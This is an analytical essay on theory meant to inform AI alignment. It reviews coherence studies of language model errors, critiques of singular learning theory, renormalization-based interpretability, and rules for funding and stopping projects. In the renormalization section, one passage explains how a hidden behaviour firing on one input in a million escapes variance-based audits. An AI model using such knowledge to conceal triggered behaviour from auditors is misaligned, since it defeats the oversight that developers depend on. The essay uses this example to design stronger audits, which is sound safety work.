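If real systems become more like ideal agents as they improve, predictions based on such agents should become more accurate. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, partly because researchers measure different kinds of consistency.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single utility function could account for many separate choices that language models made between described outcomes. The models' preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. Random choices would be unlikely to produce this coherence, since they form a cycle among three outcomes a quarter of the time. The result supports describing a model's stated preferences with a utility function, but choosing between two descriptions is much easier than pursuing an outcome through a long series of actions.

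Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently or unpredictably. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, for example when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts. A model that skilfully pursued the wrong goal would have high bias and low variance.

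They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, though not every model on every task. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-median reasoning were clearly more incoherent, although about as accurate as the shorter ones.

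Model size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a simple function step by step. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell faster. The networks seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

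A model can improve even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.02 and 0.06. The total error falls from 0.40 to 0.08, but variance's share of it, called incoherence, rises from 25 to 75 per cent. Hägele and colleagues found with o4-mini that averaging $E$ answers divides the variance by about $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. With eight answers, the large model's incoherence would fall to 27 per cent. An agent that acts in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

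These results count against assuming that greater capability automatically produces a consistent optimizer. They are weaker evidence about whether future systems will pursue harmful goals. The tasks had known correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues did not think the training objectives conflicted with the tasks in any important way. They warn that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. The models are also from 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

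The two studies are compatible, because a model can have consistent preferences and still make unpredictable mistakes when it acts on them. A small consistent tendency can also matter more over many actions than in a single one. Suppose each action pushes some outcome in an unwanted direction by 0.01 on average, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of about 1. In one action, variance makes up 99.99 per cent of the squared error. After a million actions, the consistent pushes add up to 10,000, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about 1,000. Variance is then about 1 per cent of the squared error.

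The calculation assumes that random errors are independent, but in a real task one mistake can lead to others. Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence grew with the number of steps in their experiments. Whether ideal agents are a good guide to long tasks therefore depends on which part of the error grows faster. Researchers could measure this by giving the same system longer and longer tasks.

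## Choosing theoretical work meant to inform alignment

A theoretical project can take years, and for much of that time nobody may know whether its limit describes a real system. People who choose or fund alignment research can reduce this risk by applying the earlier checks before the work begins. The checks then become five questions:

1. Which property of real models should the project explain or predict? "How networks generalize" is too broad, but researchers can measure when a model learns to match brackets.
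2. Does the limit keep that property?
3. How large is the correction for a model of realistic size, with a realistic amount of data?
4. What measurement would show that the theory has failed?
5. Which safety decision depends on the result? It might be whether to release a model, which stage of training to inspect, or which data to remove.

A theory can be accurate and still do nothing for safety if no possible result would change what anyone does.

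Two current programmes are good test cases for the questions. Singular learning theory relies on a limit of infinite data. The other uses infinite-width networks and renormalization to work out what models have learned.

### The free-energy formula

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which different parameters can give the same predictions. For example, doubling the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weight coming out doesn't change the network's predictions.

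The theory describes a Bayesian learner. After $n$ training examples, the probability of a parameter setting $w$ is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$, where $L_n$ is the average training loss and $\varphi$ is the prior. Adding this up over a region of parameters and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy:

$$F_n = -\ln\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\ln n$$

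Here $w_0$ is the best parameter setting in the region. The approximation holds for large $n$ and omits terms that grow no faster than $\ln\ln n$. The learner puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest free energy, so a smaller $\lambda$ can make up for a worse fit.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains the learning coefficient $\lambda$ in terms of volume. Near a minimum, the volume of parameters whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value usually shrinks as $\epsilon^\lambda$. For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, $\lambda$ is 1, so making $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller makes the area 10,000 times smaller. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, $\lambda$ is 1/4, so the same change makes the area only 10 times smaller. In a classical model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is always $d/2$.

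The volume also explains the logarithm in the formula. With $n$ examples, the learner can hardly distinguish parameters whose losses differ by less than about $1/n$. The parameters whose losses are this close to the lowest loss make up a share of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of that share is $\lambda\ln n$.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two numbers. Its weights can form a regular pentagon, which ignores one input, or a regular hexagon. The pentagon has $\lambda = 7$ and a loss of 0.0687, and the hexagon has $\lambda = 8.5$ and a loss of 0.0482. At $n = 100$, the hexagon's better fit lowers the formula's total by 2.1, but its greater complexity raises it by 6.9, so the pentagon is more probable under the posterior. At $n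 = 1{,}000$ the figures are 20.6 and 10.4, and the hexagon is more probable. The switch comes at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and confirmed that such a switch occurs.

The neglected terms matter at this size. If they favoured the pentagon by 3, the switch would come at about 615 examples instead. They also lose importance slowly, because $\ln n$ is only about 28 even for a trillion examples.

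### Whether the formula applies to trained networks

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues that the theory does not explain why networks predict well on new data. Classical theory already explains this for any well-behaved learner given infinite data, but the puzzle is why networks succeed with limited data. Skalse also objects that a low $\lambda$ need not mean a simple function, because $\lambda$ depends on how parameters map to functions.

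Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters, but one parameter is enough. Suppose a learner can produce only functions of the form $(1-v^3)\,x^9$. It produces $x^9$ at $v = 0$ and the simpler zero function at $v = 1$. To get the coefficient right to within 0.001, $v$ can be anywhere between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ for $x^9$, but has to be within about 0.0003 of 1 for the zero function. If both functions fit the data and all values of $v$ are equally likely beforehand, the learner is about 300 times as likely to end up near $x^9$ as near the zero function. The value of $\lambda$ is 1/6 for $x^9$ and 1/2 for the zero function.

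Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, accepted much of this in the discussion below Skalse's post. Murfet separated two questions. One is how a model with too many parameters can predict well at all, and Murfet thought the theory comes close to answering it. The other is why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, which it is far from answering. For a Bayesian learner, the theory gives an expected error of roughly

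$$L_0 + \frac{\lambda+\nu}{n}$$

where $L_0$ is the lowest achievable loss and $\nu$ is another number that depends on the geometry of the loss. Murfet's defence was that this reduces the open question to why networks have small values of $L_0$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$. Murfet also conceded that popular accounts had led readers to think the theory explained more, and saw its main value in understanding how structure emerges during training.

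Many people instead object that developers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Skalse does not share this objection, because experiments suggest that the two often give similar results. But they can differ completely, as the parity task showed, and *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) listed the relationship between them as an open problem. Chen and colleagues found that gradient descent on their tiny network moved in steps from simple, high-loss solutions to complex, low-loss ones, as the Bayesian account would suggest. This is only moderate evidence, since deep linear networks also learn in stages, and theorists have explained this without Bayesian arguments.

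*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) provides a more direct link. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material. For reasonable settings, it finds that if training settles into a local steady state, the distribution of its parameters is a modified Bayesian posterior that accounts for which parameters training can reach. Developers may stop training a large model long before it settles, so this condition may not hold. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) raises a separate problem, that the loss on the fixed dataset used in training may differ in shape from the loss in the infinite-data limit.

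### Singularities that are only approximate

Vaintrob objects to the limit even for Bayesian learners. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the formula keeps the number of parameters fixed while the data grow without bound, and in the worst case it might become accurate only with exponentially more examples than parameters. The formula also requires exact singularities, which almost any small imperfection removes.

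The loss $w^4 + 0.001w^2$ is an example. Very close to zero, the second term is larger, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. But with 10,000 examples, the learner allows losses up to about 0.0001, so $w$ can be almost 0.1. At that distance the first term is about ten times the second, and the loss behaves as if $\lambda$ were about 1/4. The exact limit becomes a good approximation only well beyond a million examples. With fewer examples, the idealized loss $w^4$, which has an exact singularity, describes the learner better, much as an infinite three-dimensional magnet can describe a thin film.

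Defenders can therefore reply that approximate singularities are enough. This works when a clear gap separates the steep directions from the nearly flat ones, but Vaintrob argues that large networks often lack one. The singular values of trained weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in different directions, roughly follow a power law $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the thousandth value is 0.063 and the two-thousandth is 0.048, so there is no natural place to start treating them as zero. Vaintrob reports that, in a model of factorizing such a matrix, the singular approximation gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

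Vaintrob still values much of the experimental work in this field. Free energy and related quantities are meaningful for any Bayesian learner, and researchers can measure them without assuming that a singularity explains the results.

### A test on a language model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran the kind of test a funder should ask for. They studied how the language model Pythia-1B closes nested brackets. By removing or altering parts of the model, they identified 26 of its 144 components as the circuit for this task. They then checked whether they could identify the same components from the geometry of the loss.

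At the end of training, the rank correlation between a component's estimated learning coefficient and the effect of removing it was 0.64, where 1 means identical rankings. On brackets in natural text, it fell to 0.16. The lower figure is a reason not to rely on the method there, though it doesn't clearly show that the method failed, because the circuit for natural text had not been identified.

The experiment is also evidence on whether the theory adds anything to ordinary curvature. The standard estimator samples parameters near the trained ones, but Ji and colleagues found that it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so they sampled only where the predictions stayed the same. In a typical case there, everything beyond the quadratic approximation added only 0.03 per cent to the estimate. The estimate also didn't level off when they made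 the sampling 100 times more sensitive to small losses. It grew roughly fifteenfold, because there was no gap in the curvatures. These results support Vaintrob's objection, though only for one model and one artificial task.

If the method worked reliably, it could help developers decide which stage of training to inspect. *Patterning* (2026) uses the coefficient to decide how to steer training towards one of several solutions that fit equally well. Given the evidence from Pythia-1B, developers choosing which components to inspect should also try simpler curvature measures.

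### Renormalization as a guide to interpretability

When interpretability researchers explain what happens inside a network, they always leave out some details, and they usually cannot guarantee that these details are harmless. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Vaintrob and colleagues propose adapting renormalization to address this problem. They want to find natural scales in a network, determine which features matter at each scale, and give guarantees, or at least warnings, about when one can ignore the rest.

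One of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. A shorter list might have a single feature for scientists, which a longer list might split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The length of the list is a kind of resolution, but the researcher chooses it, and it may not match any scale the network uses.

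The kernel limit, with its corrections for finite width, is a possible starting point. *Renormalization Redux*, which presents the same programme in plainer terms, warns that it may be too weak for modern networks. The paper predicts that Gaussian methods will describe only what remains after a more detailed interpretation has captured the main behaviour. It compares this to how physicists model a metal with impurities, treating the nearest impurities individually and the distant ones as noise. Early experiments on handwritten digits gave good results, but these images are unusually easy for Gaussian methods. The theorem by Hänni and Vaintrob gives some reason to start from the feature-learning limit instead.

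Greenspan and colleagues are open about what is missing:

- They do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense that physicists use.
- Nobody knows which scale to use, and there may be several, such as the length of a text passage or the eigenvalues of a kernel.
- It is unclear which parts of a network count as close together. In physics distance settles this, and a bad choice could make the simplified description harder to understand than the original.
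- Width, learning rate and dataset size affect what a network learns, but they are not themselves scales along which to average out detail.

A further difficulty for safety is that harmful behaviour may be rare, so a description of a network can be accurate on average and still miss the behaviour an auditor is looking for. Suppose the activation along some direction is zero except on one input in a million, when it reaches 100 and triggers a hidden behaviour. Its variance is only 0.01. A method that ranks directions by variance would discard this direction, and Gaussian noise with the same variance would almost never reach even 1.

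An early test would be to take an existing interpretation of a language model, replace everything it leaves out with Gaussian noise that has the same means and covariances, and see whether the behaviour of interest changes. The test should include inputs chosen to trigger rare behaviour. The result would help developers decide whether to rely on an internal audit before releasing a model. Nobody can estimate the correction until someone chooses a scale, so it makes more sense to fund one test on one behaviour than a general theory.

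### Disagreements about which problems to choose

Researchers who agree about the mathematics can still disagree about which work is worth doing. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem from December 2024, John Wentworth accuses most of the field of working on easy problems instead of those that might decide whether humanity survives. LeCun made a similar complaint about machine learning theory, and both compared the practice to searching under a street light.

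Wentworth's explanation is mainly about selection. In his example, Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, realizes she is making no progress, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate and gets small but visible results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. The field gradually fills with people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters. He adds that newcomers often turn away from a hard problem as soon as they see no way to begin, and recommends recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist.

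Wentworth's post assumes that most alignment research is of this kind and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth criticizes is sensible prioritization, since a problem has to be tractable as well as important. Another found the account insightful but thought that researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity. The selection argument doesn't favour theory over experiment, because theorems are visible results too, as the long series of width bounds for the kernel regime shows. Barak's defence of starting with tractable cases also applies to Bob, provided he then moves on to harder ones.

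Hoogland (2023), in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, similarly argued that theorists take the wrong limits and compete to prove bounds that reveal nothing about real systems. Hoogland dismissed the neural tangent kernel in particular and considered singular learning theory the most likely route to a real theory. Commenters asked for predictions made in advance, and one said that singular learning theory met this standard less well than the kernel did. Hoogland also warned that theory in general could speed up AI capabilities, misdirect attention, or absorb talented people without helping anyone.

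Others expect little from theory of any kind. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks, and that alignment will probably be similar. Experiments on the newest models have the advantage of involving no idealization to correct for. But their results may not hold for the next model, and judging whether they will requires some explanation of why they occurred.

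Theorists of training dynamics hope to provide such an account. Simon and colleagues argue that governments will probably have to regulate AI, and that a technology nobody can describe clearly is hard to regulate. A theory that identified the important variables could help with oversight and put interpretability on firmer foundations. Hoogland (2025) makes a related argument in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* from the history of steam engines, which engineers needed to understand scientifically to prevent disasters. These are good reasons for a field to have some theory, but they are too general to support one project over another, because they are not tied to any decision that a particular result would change.

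People also disagree about how much a young theory should already explain. In a discussion of Lawrence Chan's *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, one commenter compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when no single tool explained the sun but physicists needed all of them to reach a theory that did. Chan, who has since become more favourable to some of this theory, replied that physicists in the 1930s already knew what the sun was made of and had a good idea of where its energy came from. Chan suggested that an ambitious programme should be able to state a clear new insight or produce interesting experimental results. That seems a fair standard for large grants, though a small exploratory project might not meet it at the start.

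### Deciding when to stop

People agree more easily on what would count as failure before they have spent years on a project. A plan for stopping needs a stated failure condition, an early test on a real model, and a date for review.

The neural tangent kernel shows how this could have worked. Suppose a group had decided in early 2019 to use the kernel limit to explain ordinary image networks, and had agreed to stop if, after a year, the best available kernel still made at least a quarter more errors on CIFAR-10 than a trained network of the same design. The exact kernel that Arora and colleagues computed later that year made about a third more errors, so the group would have stopped at its first review.

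It would have had no reason to abandon the kernel altogether, since the limit still had other uses. A stopping rule should therefore apply to each use of a theory separately.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder has ten two-year projects and that two of them would succeed. Funding all ten to the end takes 240 months of work, or 120 per success. If a three-month test stops 80 per cent of the failures and wrongly stops 10 per cent of the successes, the expected work falls to about 101 months for 1.8 successes, or 56 per success. If the test wrongly stops half of the successes, each remaining success still takes only about 85 months, but half of the useful results are lost. Short tests therefore suit projects expected to produce a measurement soon, and a funder who wants slower foundational work should allow more time before the first review.

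For the two current programmes, the rules might look like this:

| | Singular learning theory | Renormalization for interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The learning coefficient shows which components carry out a task | The details that an interpretation leaves out do not affect a chosen behaviour |
| Early test | Identify a circuit on natural text, then repeat the comparison by Ji and colleagues | Replace the omitted details with matching Gaussian noise in an existing language model |
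| Failure condition | A simpler curvature measure ranks the components at least as well | The behaviour changes by more than an agreed amount, including on rare inputs |
| Review | After six months | After one year |

Someone outside the project should join the review, because the researchers can almost always think of one more correction to calculate. If they want to continue after a failed test, they should have to name a new use for the theory and a new test for it.
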